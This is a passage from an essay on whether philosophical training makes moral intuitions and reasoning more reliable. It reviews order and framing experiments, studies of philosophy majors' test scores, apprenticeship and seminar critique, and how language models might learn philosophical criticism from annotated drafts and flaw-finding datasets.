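Participants also answered questions modelled on the "Asian disease" problem, which Kahneman devised with the psychologist Amos Tversky. A disease threatens to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody, so it also saves 200 on average. A second wording describes the same options by how many people will die. A similar pair of questions concerned a nuclear accident. On the first question they saw, 79 percent of philosophers chose the risky programme when the wording was about deaths, and only 32 percent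 when it was about lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. The wording changed the share choosing the risky programme by 47 percentage points among philosophers and 40 among the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for philosophers who resisted these order effects. Of the philosophers, 77 percent said they already knew both the trolley problem and the doctrine of the double effect, 40 percent said they already had a stable opinion about them, and 20 percent said they were experts on them. None of these groups showed smaller order effects than the remaining philosophers. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 percent rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56 percent when it came second, compared with 42 and 52 percent of the other philosophers. That comparison included only 99 specialists,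 so their larger shift may well be due to chance. The subgroup comparisons could also have missed a modest benefit of expertise, but they would probably have shown a large one.

One 2012 result did not recur. Order no longer affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of the double effect, with 59 percent endorsing it after seeing Switch first and 62 percent after seeing it second. Only 66 philosophers had taken the new questionnaire under conditions close to the old ones, too few to tell whether the earlier result was a fluke. The evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it changes their judgments about cases.

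### Objections to the experiments

Rini found the 2012 results puzzling, because experts should not need to work out a new answer to a familiar question. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Rini imagined asking Peter Singer, who has written for decades about duties to the distant poor, whether it is consistent to save a child drowning nearby while giving nothing to relieve poverty. Singer would remember what he thinks, and the order of the questions would make no difference. Perhaps the philosophers whose answers depended on the order had never settled on an answer to the trolley problem, or knew that their answers varied and so would not have based a theory on them.

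The 2015 study included a question about stability partly in response to this objection. Rini replied that professionals may be reluctant to call their opinions in their own field unstable, and proposed testing philosophers who use a particular intuition in their work and believe it to be reliable. That would be a fairer test of the expertise defence. Schwitzgebel himself doubts that the order of the cases would sway Frances Kamm or John Martin Fischer, who have both written at length on such cases. But if only a few leading specialists are unaffected, the defence covers far fewer philosophers than its proponents intended.

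Another objection, from Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, is that people might learn something from one case that gives them a good reason to judge the next one differently. Schwitzgebel thinks this is unlikely for people who have known the cases for years. Learning from an earlier case also can't explain the effect of wording in the disease problem, because that comparison used only the first question of that kind each person saw.

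The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than it looks. If so, the wording should have affected both questions equally. But answers to the second question were closer to an even split, as if people were trying to be consistent with the choice they had just made.

It is harder to know how far the results apply outside the experiment. Philosophers rarely judge several cases within a few minutes, with no theory in mind and no colleague to argue with. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends the standard methods of ethics partly by arguing that expertise with thought experiments depends on how people consider the scenarios. This is plausible, but it means that the expertise lies in a longer process of argument and revision, and that a philosopher's first reaction to a case has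 no special authority.

### Other biases and mixed results

In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) tested whether people judge an action differently depending on who performs it. In a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a captain is about to have twenty people shot, but offers to release the others if a visitor kills one of them. The researchers asked 40 undergraduates and 62 professional philosophers whether the visitor was morally obliged to accept. Among the undergraduates, 19 percent said yes when the visitor was "you" and 53 percent when he was "Jim". The philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 36 percent saying yes for "you" and 9 percent for "Jim". A second experiment, with 49 philosophers and a version of Switch, found a similar reversal.

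These samples were small, and the finding has not held up well. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, looked for the same bias in a larger experiment and found it in neither philosophers nor lay people. A related report, that the smell of a disinfectant influenced philosophers' moral judgments, is also doubtful because it belongs to research on priming, which studies how slight and seemingly unrelated cues affect behaviour. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, observes that priming research has had serious failures of replication, whereas research on the effects of wording still looks solid.

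Horvath and Wiegmann gave moral philosophers and lay people five scenarios, each based on a known bias. In one, a shark threatens five swimmers, and a man named Carl can save them by making loud noises. The noises would draw the shark towards Carl, and it would kill a fisherman swimming between them. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should make noises "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others rated the same claim with an ending that said the fisherman would be killed.

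Across all five scenarios, wording influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat larger in lay people, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. When each scenario was analysed separately, wording significantly influenced the philosophers only in the disease problem. It also significantly influenced lay people in the shark case, and Horvath and Wiegmann take this as a genuine advantage for the philosophers. The evidence for this advantage is thin, because the lay result would no longer be significant after a correction for testing several scenarios, and a significant effect in one group but not in another does not establish that the two groups differ. Horvath and Wiegmann also point out that nobody could have predicted from the armchair which biases philosophers would resist.

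Other studies have similarly uneven results. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, describes one in which ethicists judged pushing someone in front of a train differently if they had first seen a version with four extra options, while lay people showed no significant effect. In another, philosophers were more consistent than lay people about whether they would enter a machine that gives its users a lifetime of pleasant illusions, but 29 percent of them still contradicted themselves. A 2022 study by Eugen Fischer, Paul Engelhardt and Aurélie Herbelot found some differences in how well philosophers and lay people handle concepts, but these did not make the philosophers less prone to the bias it tested, or their judgments appreciably more accurate, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* (2022).

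In July 2026, Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe invited philosophers to take part in a new survey on intuitions and expertise (The Experimental Philosophy Blog, 2026).

### What a bias implies about accuracy

Two groups can have the same bias and still differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose there is a right answer to whether two cases are equivalent, and philosophers give it 85 percent of the time when the cases come in one order and 65 percent in the other, while novices give it 60 and 40 percent of the time. The order changes each group's accuracy by 20 points, but philosophers are right 75 percent of the time on average and novices only 50 percent. Chess masters, for example, have biases but are still much more accurate than novices.

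A bias limits how accurate a group can be. Let *p* be the proportion who give one of two possible answers when the cases come in one order, and *q* the proportion who give that same answer when the order is reversed. If the right answer is the same in both orders, and equal numbers of people see each, the group's accuracy is either (*p* + *q*)/2 or 1 − (*p* + *q*)/2, depending on which answer is right. For the philosophers of 2012, *p* was 0.73 and *q* was 0.54, so at most 63.5 percent of them were right about whether Push and Switch are equivalent. If the cases differ, only 36.5 percent were right.

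The same calculation shows why these experiments cannot rank philosophers against other people. Averaged over the two wordings of the disease problem, 55.5 percent of the philosophers and 63 percent of the other academics chose the risky programme. Which group did better depends on which programme was the right choice. Perhaps neither programme is better, in which case the only mistake is to choose differently because of the wording. Tobia and colleagues accept that philosophers might be more reliable when these biases are absent. They add that it is far from clear how anyone could show this, because most of the methods philosophers favour for checking moral claims rely on moral intuitions.

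Horvath tries to get around the problem by asking what great expertise would look like from the outside. In chess, an average international master beats an average club player about 97 percent of the time and loses about once in 176 games. If philosophers were masters of this kind, their judgments about cases should at least be very different from those of lay people, and on the whole they are not. One study used an imagined case in which the mathematician Kurt Gödel stole his theorem from an unknown man called Schmidt, and asked participants whom people mean when they use the name "Gödel". About 84 percent of philosophers of language and 77 percent of lay people gave the answer that the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous, which is that they still mean Gödel, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

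This is good evidence that philosophers have no large advantage in judging such cases, but weaker evidence that they have none at all, because chess masters and beginners also agree about easy positions. Anyone who can use names may be able to see whom a name refers to, and expertise might matter only in harder cases. But philosophers' behaviour fits Horvath's view. An amateur chess player usually defers when a grandmaster says that a move feels wrong. Students do not defer in this way to a leading philosopher's intuition about knowledge, and the philosopher would be troubled if the students did not share it.

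Even if the experiments had found philosophers to be perfectly consistent, that would not show they were right. Someone who always approves of whatever saves the most lives will approve of Push regardless of the order or wording of the cases, and someone who thinks killing is never permissible will just as consistently reject it. Neither shows any bias, but their verdicts conflict, so at least one of them is wrong.

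Instability is therefore the more informative result, because it shows that something other than the facts of the case is influencing the answer, even if nobody knows the right answer. Schwitzgebel estimates that order typically shifts 10 to 20 percent of opinions, so most philosophers may be unaffected by any one manipulation. But a philosophical argument often depends on several judgments. If three judgments each independently have an 80 percent chance of being stable, the chance that all three are stable is about 51 percent.

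### Whether studying philosophy improves reasoning

Philosophers look much better in studies of argumentative skill. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn found in 1991 that philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than her comparison groups, which included schoolteachers. In 2010 Jonathan Livengood and colleagues found that philosophers did better than other people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of simple arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers. For example, if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? Many people think of 100 minutes, but the right answer is 5, because each machine takes 5 minutes to make one widget.

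Neither result shows that philosophers learned these skills from philosophy, since people who already reason well may be more likely to study it. In *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2024) gave a version of the reflection test to students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course, and the students already scored far above the general population. Prinzing and Vazquez concluded at the time that there was no good evidence that studying philosophy caused the differences between philosophers and other people.

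In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) looked for such evidence in surveys that American students fill in when they start college and again when they finish. Their data cover 649,511 students at 804 colleges and universities, of whom 4,843 majored in philosophy. The students reported their scores on the SAT, a test for college applicants. Those who graduated between 1994 and 2004 also reported their scores on the GRE and the LSAT, the tests for graduate school and law school, if they had taken them. From 2010 the surveys instead asked students to rate themselves on two sets of questions. "Habits of Mind" covers traits such as curiosity and intellectual rigour, and "Pluralistic Orientation" roughly measures open-mindedness.

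Students clearly self-selected into philosophy. An SAT verbal score one standard deviation higher went with 57 percent higher odds of majoring in it. Fewer than 1 percent of students chose philosophy, so the increase was from roughly 7 in 1,000 to 12 in 1,000. First-year scores one standard deviation higher on Habits of Mind and Pluralistic Orientation went with 34 and 13 percent higher odds, respectively. Math scores made no significant difference.

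Prinzing and Vazquez then estimated how philosophy majors differed at the end of college from other students who had started with the same scores. The reasoning is that schooling, family income and similar influences have mostly had their effect by the time students arrive, so the starting scores already reflect them. If self-selection fully explained the philosophy majors' lead, that lead should disappear in this comparison.

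| Outcome | Starting score held equal | Philosophy majors' lead in standard deviations | Rank among majors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | SAT | 0.48 (573 points against 540) | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT, mainly a test of logic | SAT | 0.35 (157 points against 155) | 1st of 57 |
| GRE Quantitative | SAT | No significant difference | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of Mind | First-year answers | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
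| Pluralistic Orientation | First-year answers | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

Philosophy majors did not do unusually well on the mathematics test, which makes the other results more convincing. If they were just more ambitious than other students with the same SAT scores, or better at taking tests, they should have stood out in mathematics too. They led on the tests closest to what students practise in philosophy courses, which is reading difficult prose and working out what follows from a claim.

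Only a minority of students take the GRE or the LSAT, so the philosophy majors who took them might have been an unusually strong group. Prinzing and Vazquez checked whether high SAT scores were a stronger predictor of taking the tests among philosophy majors than among other students, and found no sign that they were. They also repeated the analysis, weighting each student according to how likely someone with the same parental education, household income, religion, politics and other characteristics was to major in philosophy. The estimates hardly changed.

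Adjusting for SAT scores may not remove all of the selection effect, because the SAT has no section devoted to logical reasoning. Suppose future philosophy majors arrive at college 0.7 standard deviations ahead in logic, and the adjustment removes only half of this lead. They would still be 0.35 ahead on the LSAT four years later, the lead Prinzing and Vazquez found, even if their courses had taught them nothing. Nobody knows how large the initial lead is or how much of it the adjustment removes. Prinzing and Vazquez suggest giving students the same reasoning test at the start and end of college, which would largely settle whether studying philosophy improves reasoning.

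Some causes may also arise during college. Students who find they are bad at analysing arguments may leave philosophy for another subject, and students who plan to study law may both choose philosophy and prepare harder for the LSAT. Philosophy majors were about three and a half times as likely as others to take that test. A randomised experiment would rule out such explanations, but few students would agree to have their major assigned at random. One reader of Daily Nous (2025) proposed a massive twin study instead.

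The self-ratings are weaker evidence than the tests. Philosophy teachers praise open-mindedness and the questioning of assumptions, so their students may learn to describe themselves that way without behaving any differently. Adjusting for first-year answers doesn't correct for this if four years of philosophy have changed how students like to see themselves. Students also reported their own test scores, but a score is a definite number, so it is harder to inflate than a judgment of one's own curiosity.

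Prinzing and Vazquez cite a smaller 2024 study by Farieta and Delprato, which matched Colombian trainee schoolteachers with similar backgrounds. It also suggests that studying philosophy helps, in this case by improving students' ability to reconstruct and evaluate the arguments in a text. But a 1986 study found that a 40-hour university course in formal logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test an "if–then" rule. A few months of logic may be too little, or the skill may not carry over to unfamiliar problems.

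### Better reasoning without steadier judgments

Studying philosophy probably makes undergraduates somewhat better at reading and reasoning, but years of further training seem to do little to protect philosophers' judgments about moral cases from the effects of order and wording. The two sets of studies tested different people on different tasks, so they cannot show that the same person gets better at reasoning without gaining more reliable intuitions. But they do make it unsafe to assume that people who reason well have reliable intuitions. Changing the wording of the disease problem affected philosophers' answers at least as much as other academics', even though philosophers scored higher on the reflection test.

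This combination can arise because logic rules out holding that Push and Switch are equivalent, that Switch is permissible and that Push is not, but doesn't settle which of the three claims to give up. The order in which the cases appear may decide that, and a skilled philosopher can then find a respectable principle to support the result. The 2012 finding about the doctrine of the double effect suggested that this happens, and the later study found that philosophers who had seen Push instead of Drop took a harsher view of harming people face to face. Other academics showed no detectable change. If these results hold up, skill in argument can make a judgment that depends on the order of the cases look better supported than it is.

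The evidence for skill is also stronger partly because skill is easier to measure. Researchers can use the LSAT's answer key to see whether students improve, but the trolley problem has no key, so philosophers' answers to it could improve without anyone noticing. Studies of bias can detect one type of failure, changing one's answer for no good reason, and philosophers do about as badly on it as everyone else.

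Such failures could still provide feedback without any ground truth about the answers. A teacher could give students the same case twice, some months apart and in different words, and show them where they had contradicted themselves. Horvath notes that philosophers typically get no feedback on whether irrelevant factors influence their intuitions, and that the profession hardly discussed the matter before experimental philosophers raised it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback is a more promising remedy than logic or reflection. Such exercises might make philosophers' judgments more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

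## Apprenticeship and learning from examples

Philosophers may get almost no feedback on their intuitions, but they get a lot on their writing, first from teachers. In an Oxford tutorial, for example, an undergraduate discusses an essay for about an hour with a tutor and up to two other students, and often has another essay to write for the next week.

Suppose the essay contains the sentence "Our choices have causes, so we could never have chosen differently." The tutor may stop at the word "so" and ask what "could" means. The student may mean that no other choice was possible given exactly the same past. That follows only if causes guarantee their effects, which the essay hasn't argued. Or the student may mean that people would have made the same choice even if they had wanted something else. That doesn't follow, because what people want may be among the causes. The student rewrites the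 sentence and discovers that the next page depended on confusing the two meanings. After a term of this, the student begins to check each inference before the tutor asks about it.

A tutor's feedback is prompt and identifies the exact words at issue. Who the tutor is hardly matters on a point of logic, because any competent tutor would object to the same step. It matters more when the tutor calls an example far-fetched or says a view deserves more sympathy, because another tutor might disagree.

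Judgments of this second sort become more important during a doctorate. The student typically proposes a question that is too large, and the supervisor suggests a smaller one. The student then drafts a chapter, receives comments and revises it, and they repeat this for several years. The supervisor may point out that somebody answered an objection decades ago, or that a reply is correct but too obvious to be worth a chapter. Correcting a chapter line by line takes hours, and some graduate students get little such correction.

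Students also learn by reading admired work slowly, often writing out its argument as numbered premises and a conclusion. Many read "A Defense of Abortion" (1971), in which Judith Jarvis Thomson grants her opponents' premise that a foetus is a person and argues that abortion can be permissible anyway. A student who has studied the paper closely can learn her strategy as well as her argument, and may later apply it to free will by granting that every choice has a cause and asking whether blame would then be unfair.

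### How a skill passes on without stated rules

Nobody has written down a rule for when to grant an opponent's premise, and a supervisor who judges this well may be unable to explain how they know. Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. One of his examples in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) is riding a bicycle. Cyclists balance by steering towards the side they are falling to, and for a given angle of lean, the curvature of their path must be inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and memorising it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

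Polanyi thought that people pass on such skills by example. An apprentice who watches and imitates a master picks up the rules of the craft, including some the master does not consciously know. But the apprentice has to trust the master's methods before understanding why they work, and Polanyi accepted that this meant submitting to authority.

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, described the same process in physics. Students often find that they have understood a chapter perfectly but cannot solve the problems at the end. Kuhn thought they need to see how a new problem resembles one they have already solved. He called the solved problems that a scientific community shares "exemplars". Galileo, for instance, found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and saw that a pendulum behaves similarly. Christiaan Huygens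 then analysed a swinging solid body as a collection of Galileo's simple pendulums, and Daniel Bernoulli found a way to treat water flowing out of a tank as if it were Huygens's pendulum.

Thomson's paper can serve philosophers as an exemplar in much the same way. Polanyi and Kuhn can therefore explain how philosophers acquire a skill that they and their teachers cannot put into words. But the learners in Polanyi's and Kuhn's examples can find out that they are wrong. A cyclist with bad habits falls over, and anyone who doubted Bernoulli could measure the water. Philosophical works, by contrast, become exemplars mostly because other philosophers find them impressive.

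### Chains of teachers and pupils

If apprenticeship passes on something valuable, eminent philosophers should often have had eminent teachers. The sociologist Randall Collins looked for such links in *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), a history of philosophical networks in Europe and Asia. According to Lundberg's *Philosophical Thought and Its Existential Basis* (2014), the book classifies 2,670 philosophers. Collins ranked them by how many pages they get in recognised histories of philosophy and counted their known links with one another. His averages for Greek philosophy between 600 BC and AD 600 were as follows.

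| Rank | Dominant | Major | Secondary | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of philosophers | 8 | 20 | 68 | 237 |
| Links with pupils | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Links with predecessors and contemporaries | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Eminent philosophers also tended to be linked with each other. Of the 28 dominant and major philosophers, 18 (64 percent) had links with others in that group, compared with 33 of the 68 secondary philosophers (just under half). This difference is smaller than the averages might suggest, and with so few people it could be due to chance. The other ten dominant and major philosophers had no known link of this kind, but a review in The New York Review of Books pointed out that philosophers who belonged to no group at all are rare in Collins's history.

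Collins (2002) thinks students gain more from these links than they could from books. In *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, he writes that people who start out in the middle of current debates have "a quick intuitive sense of what is important to do", which is much like the tacit knowledge Polanyi described. Philosophers on the periphery tend to hear of a new idea only after others have debated it several times. Collins gives even more weight to what he calls emotional energy, the confidence and enthusiasm people get from belonging to a group that others are watching. A student whom a famous teacher treats as the next great hope is likely to work harder.

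Chains of eminent teachers and pupils could exist even if the teaching had no effect, because famous teachers can choose their students. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 students will become eminent whoever teaches them. Famous teachers take 100 of the 1,000 and pick 30 of those 50. Then 30 percent of their students become eminent, compared with about 2 percent of the rest.

Famous teachers can also give their students access to jobs, publishers and readers. Access does not guarantee success, since a famous teacher has many pupils and few of them become famous. Arthur Schopenhauer studied under the eminent philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, but hardly anyone noticed his lectures in Berlin in 1820 because attention was on Hegel. He won a following only in the 1850s and 1860s, when his training was the same but philosophers had turned against Hegel.

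The historical record may exaggerate the pattern. Biographers have worked harder to find out who taught Aristotle than who taught his minor contemporaries, so some of the minor philosophers' links are probably missing. Fuller (2000), in *In Search of an Alternative Sociology of Philosophy*, also objects that Collins drew his data mainly from twentieth-century histories written for the profession. Collins's ranking therefore reflects the profession's view of who mattered, and a historian who thinks in terms of schools may well give extra pages to a great philosopher's pupils.

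Lundberg notes that Collins's theory requires the links to come before the achievements, and that showing well-known philosophers knew one another does not establish this. Collins also offers no close study of what happened when philosophers met, although plenty of documents survive from the eighteenth century onwards. He infers emotional energy from the pattern it is supposed to explain. To separate the effect of teaching from that of selection, researchers would need something like a university that assigned students to supervisors at random.

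Even if eminent teachers do make their students eminent, it doesn't follow that they make them right, since students of the same teacher can reach opposing answers. The logical positivist Rudolf Carnap and the existentialist Martin Heidegger came out of the same network of teachers, including Heinrich Rickert, who taught them both. According to Collins, by the 1930s each of their movements stood for the kind of philosophy that the other considered most meaningless.

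### A tradition's errors

The main objection to relying on apprenticeship is that it passes on a school's errors as reliably as its insights. Polanyi's apprentices cannot tell good habits from bad because they have to trust the master first, and a habit that nobody has put into words is especially hard to examine. If a department treats one kind of far-fetched example as decisive, its students will learn to produce such examples quickly and confidently, much as the pupils in Bach's story learned to apply snake oil.

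Apprenticeship can therefore explain how philosophers become competent by the standards of a tradition, but it leaves open whether those standards track the truth. Kuhn similarly observed that people who say philosophy has made no progress point out that there are still Aristotelians, rather than claiming that Aristotelians have failed to make progress with Aristotle's philosophy.

One reply is that pupils break with their teachers, as Aristotle did with Plato. In Collins's account, philosophical revolutions usually begin when well-connected students turn against their teachers. Students who only repeat a famous teacher's views get little recognition of their own, so ambitious students have a strong motive to look for the teacher's mistakes.

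Rebelling against a teacher surely exposes some errors, but rebels are rewarded for being different, and a student can be different by abandoning something true. Rebels also tend to attack what their teachers argued for openly, so an assumption that teacher and student share but have never stated can easily survive. Errors of logic are less likely to survive, because outsiders can point them out.

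### Imitating philosophical text

Language models learn from far more examples than any student. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes every current model as containing a facsimile of the world's philosophical literature from all schools and periods, along with popular articles and informal commentary.

The best-known test of how well a model can imitate a philosopher is now dated. In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who wrote about consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then asked the model the same questions and collected four of its answers to each. Participants saw all five answers to each question and tried to pick out Dennett's.

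The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 20 percent, and the researchers had expected 80. If the experts either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed at random, they recognised it about 39 percent of the time, since 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 is about 0.51. On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. A group of 98 ordinary participants did little better than chance at telling the model's answers from a human philosopher's.

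The experiment illustrates Polanyi's claim that a skill can be passed on without stated rules. Nobody gave GPT-3 rules for writing like Dennett, and the experts would have struggled to write them.

*From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how researchers use language models, goes further and takes the result as a sign that models can convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning, at least for non-specialist readers. But the participants were asked who had written an answer, not whether it was well argued. They could have mistaken a bad argument for Dennett's if it sounded like him, and they might have recognized an answer as the model's because it was better than his. Today's models write much better than GPT-3 did, so experts would probably find the task harder now. That would still show only that the answers resemble Dennett's, which is indirect evidence of good reasoning.

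A language model can imitate without copying. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* reports Google searches for some of the more striking phrases that language models had produced in philosophical conversations. The searches found no earlier use of many of them, which makes simple copying unlikely, although a new phrase can express an old or false idea.

The more serious limitation is that imitation rewards a model for reproducing mistakes as well as insights, so anyone who thinks Dennett was wrong about consciousness should expect a perfect imitation of him to be wrong in the same ways. Training on the whole literature avoids tying the model to one philosopher, but the model then learns to continue arguments for positions that contradict one another. It also learns most from what people have written about most often, which depends on fashion and the size of each school.

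### Finished papers and corrected drafts

Published papers also omit much of what a student gets from a supervisor. They present the finished argument without the earlier drafts, the supervisor's criticisms or the repairs that failed, and philosophers seldom publish arguments they gave up on. A model that imitates papers therefore gets many examples of good arguments but few of mistakes being corrected, which is a reason to think that papers are poor training data.

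This objection is easy to overstate, because philosophers publish many criticisms of each other's work, and a model can learn from those too. But a published reply may appear years after the paper it criticises, and the two philosophers often go on disagreeing about whether there was a mistake. A tutor's comment on the word "so" in a student's draft is a much more useful example, because it marks exactly where the reasoning failed and the next draft shows the correction.

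In *Should we just be building more datasets?*, Gabriel Recchia proposes collections of examples that would teach this kind of criticism more directly. Some would contain false statements or invalid steps for a model to find. Others would contain arguments that mislead without containing false statements, for instance by omitting facts that count against the conclusion. Only two of the existing collections Recchia discusses marked errors in reasoning from premises to a conclusion, and these covered only mathematics and logic.

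Recchia also wants models to learn to recognise when an argument has gone wrong, even if they can't tell where. This would be valuable in philosophy, where small errors can add up over a long argument. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, and each has a 98 percent chance of being right if all the earlier ones are. The chance that the whole argument is right is then only about 67 percent, yet a reader who considers the steps one at a time could reasonably accept every one.

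In algebra, it is easy to detect such errors by putting the solution back into the original equation and seeing whether it holds. Recchia suggests training models on examples in which this kind of check succeeds. To produce practice material, developers could start from arguments they know to be correct, have a model insert subtle errors that seem to support a wrong conclusion, and keep the ones that fool the model itself.

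Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) have since carried out part of this plan in *FindTheFlaws*, which presents five collections of questions with long worked solutions. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked its errors. The subjects are medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an artificial language with a grammar based on logic. The leading models they tested varied in how well they found the flaws, and human experts did better than the best model on some of the tasks.

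Philosophy is one of the fields that Recchia worries about, but it is not one of the five subjects. A model might become very good at finding errors in mathematics and logic and still be poor at finding them in hard philosophical problems. Recchia thinks it is important to know whether this happens before people rely on models to criticise their own work on questions that humans cannot easily judge. Researchers can test this only with philosophical arguments whose errors are already marked. Experts would mostly agree when marking invalid steps, words that change meaning halfway through and misreported views. But they would disagree about which premises about free will are false, so the method of starting from arguments known to be correct would fail for most of the questions philosophers care about.

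Tutors and supervisors already write useful comments in the margins of their students' work. With everyone's consent, developers could collect the first drafts, comments and revised drafts, and train models both to make such criticisms and to respond to them. This would be a small part of the wider programme that Carlsmith proposes, and it would supply the corrections that published papers leave out.

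It would also teach the models those teachers' tastes. Developers could reduce this problem by having philosophers from several traditions comment on each draft separately and recording where they disagree. If a Kantian and a utilitarian object to the same step, the objection is more likely to reflect a flaw in the argument than the preferences of one school, although both could share a blind spot.

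## Seminar critique and learning from objections

Philosophers also get spoken criticism at departmental seminars, where a speaker typically presents a paper for most of an hour and the audience then raises objections for about as long. Graduate students give such talks throughout their training and attend many more, so they also learn by watching which objections other people can answer.

Suppose a speaker argues that nobody deserves blame for cruelty that comes from a bad upbringing, because nobody chooses their upbringing. A listener replies that kind people did not choose theirs either, so by the same reasoning they deserve no praise. The speaker can accept this consequence or try to explain why praise is different from blame, but she can't ignore the objection. Other objections are cases about which a theory seems to give the wrong verdict.

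Seminar objections give a speaker fast feedback that is specific enough to show which premise is doubtful. But they concern defects in her argument, and her conclusion may be true even if the argument fails. Somebody else may still find a better argument for it. If she answers every objection, she has learned only that one audience didn't find a fatal flaw in an hour.

Medieval universities had an exercise in which students could become very good at defending claims, though nobody took a win as evidence that the claim was true. An opponent put forward a claim, usually one that both sides knew to be false, and the respondent had to grant whatever followed from it and deny whatever conflicted with it. A respondent who fell into contradiction lost.

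Elijah Chudnoff thinks discussion can change philosophers' intuitions as well as expose bad arguments. In *Forming Impressions*, a series of blog posts about his 2020 book, he describes much of philosophy as philosophers talking each other into what they consider better intuitions, for example by drawing distinctions and suggesting analogies. He offers this as a reply to the experiments on bias, arguing that someone who reads Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt after the lecture leading up to it is better prepared than a survey participant who reads only the story. One reader objected that there are many ways to make a set of intuitions fit together, and asked what connects the intuitions people end up with to the truth. Chudnoff answered that it may be enough to know in general that practices like drawing distinctions often help. Questions with known answers are the best place to check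 whether they do.

### Groups that argue

*Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) uses many experiments to support the theory that human reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. People tend to overlook objections to their own views, but nearly everyone can find objections to somebody else's. If so, people should reason better in a group that disagrees than alone.

The most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task, the card puzzle on which a course in formal logic did not help undergraduates. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About 10 percent of people get this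 right alone, but in a 1998 experiment 70 to 80 percent of groups did. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) reports smaller but still large gains in later experiments, from 9 to 50 percent in one and from 20 to 63 percent in another.

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested whether groups simply follow their most confident member. They gave people working alone an argument against their answer, and many switched to the correct one, although there was no group to pressure them. Mercier and Sperber add that groups sometimes reach the right answer when no member had it at the start, because different members were right about different parts of the problem.

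The effect also occurs in crowds. Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, tested 1,958 visitors to a French science fair, in groups averaging about 60. In one problem, Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John, who is not married. The visitors had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at John, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people think there is too little information to tell. After five minutes of silent thought, 12 percent had the right answer, and 84 percent did after talking to the people sitting around them.

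Psychologists say that "truth wins" when one person who has seen the answer can convince everybody else. This requires the answer to be demonstrable, so that the person who has it can prove it from things the others already accept. Mercier and Claidière asked how much compensation someone should receive for losing a little finger in an accident at work. That question had no correct answer to measure progress against, and they drew no strong conclusion from the results.

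A philosophy seminar deals with both sorts of question. Participants can demonstrate whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so the group has a good chance of reaching the correct answer. They usually can't demonstrate whether the premises are true, and on those questions the experiments give little reason to expect that the better view will prevail.

Even on questions of logic, a group can fail to adopt a correct answer that one of its members already has. Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), asked Argentinian students whether short arguments were valid. On arguments about ordinary facts, groups were right 78 percent of the time and individuals 71 percent. But when only one member of a group had been right beforehand, the group ended up right 27 percent of the time. On arguments about abortion,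 groups again did better than individuals, but the majority's opinion predicted their answers better than the assumption that one correct member would persuade the rest. Massolo and Traversi suggest that students may have been arguing for their side instead of about validity, though they call this speculative, and 92 percent of the students were on the same side. Philosophers often discuss questions they care about as much as these students cared about abortion.

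Groups can also do worse than individuals. Massolo and colleagues tested people on invalid arguments with believable conclusions. In one, the premises are that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion is that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is obviously true, but it doesn't follow. Individuals were right about arguments of this kind 61 percent of the time, and groups only about 50 percent. A likely reason is that everyone already believed the conclusion, so nobody looked for a flaw. The finding isn't settled, because the difference was smaller and not significant in a second experiment, and the abortion arguments produced a different pattern. But it fits with Mercier and Sperber's more general report that people who discuss something they already agree on tend to come away with stronger opinions, because they hear new arguments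 in favour and none against.

### Blind spots that critics share

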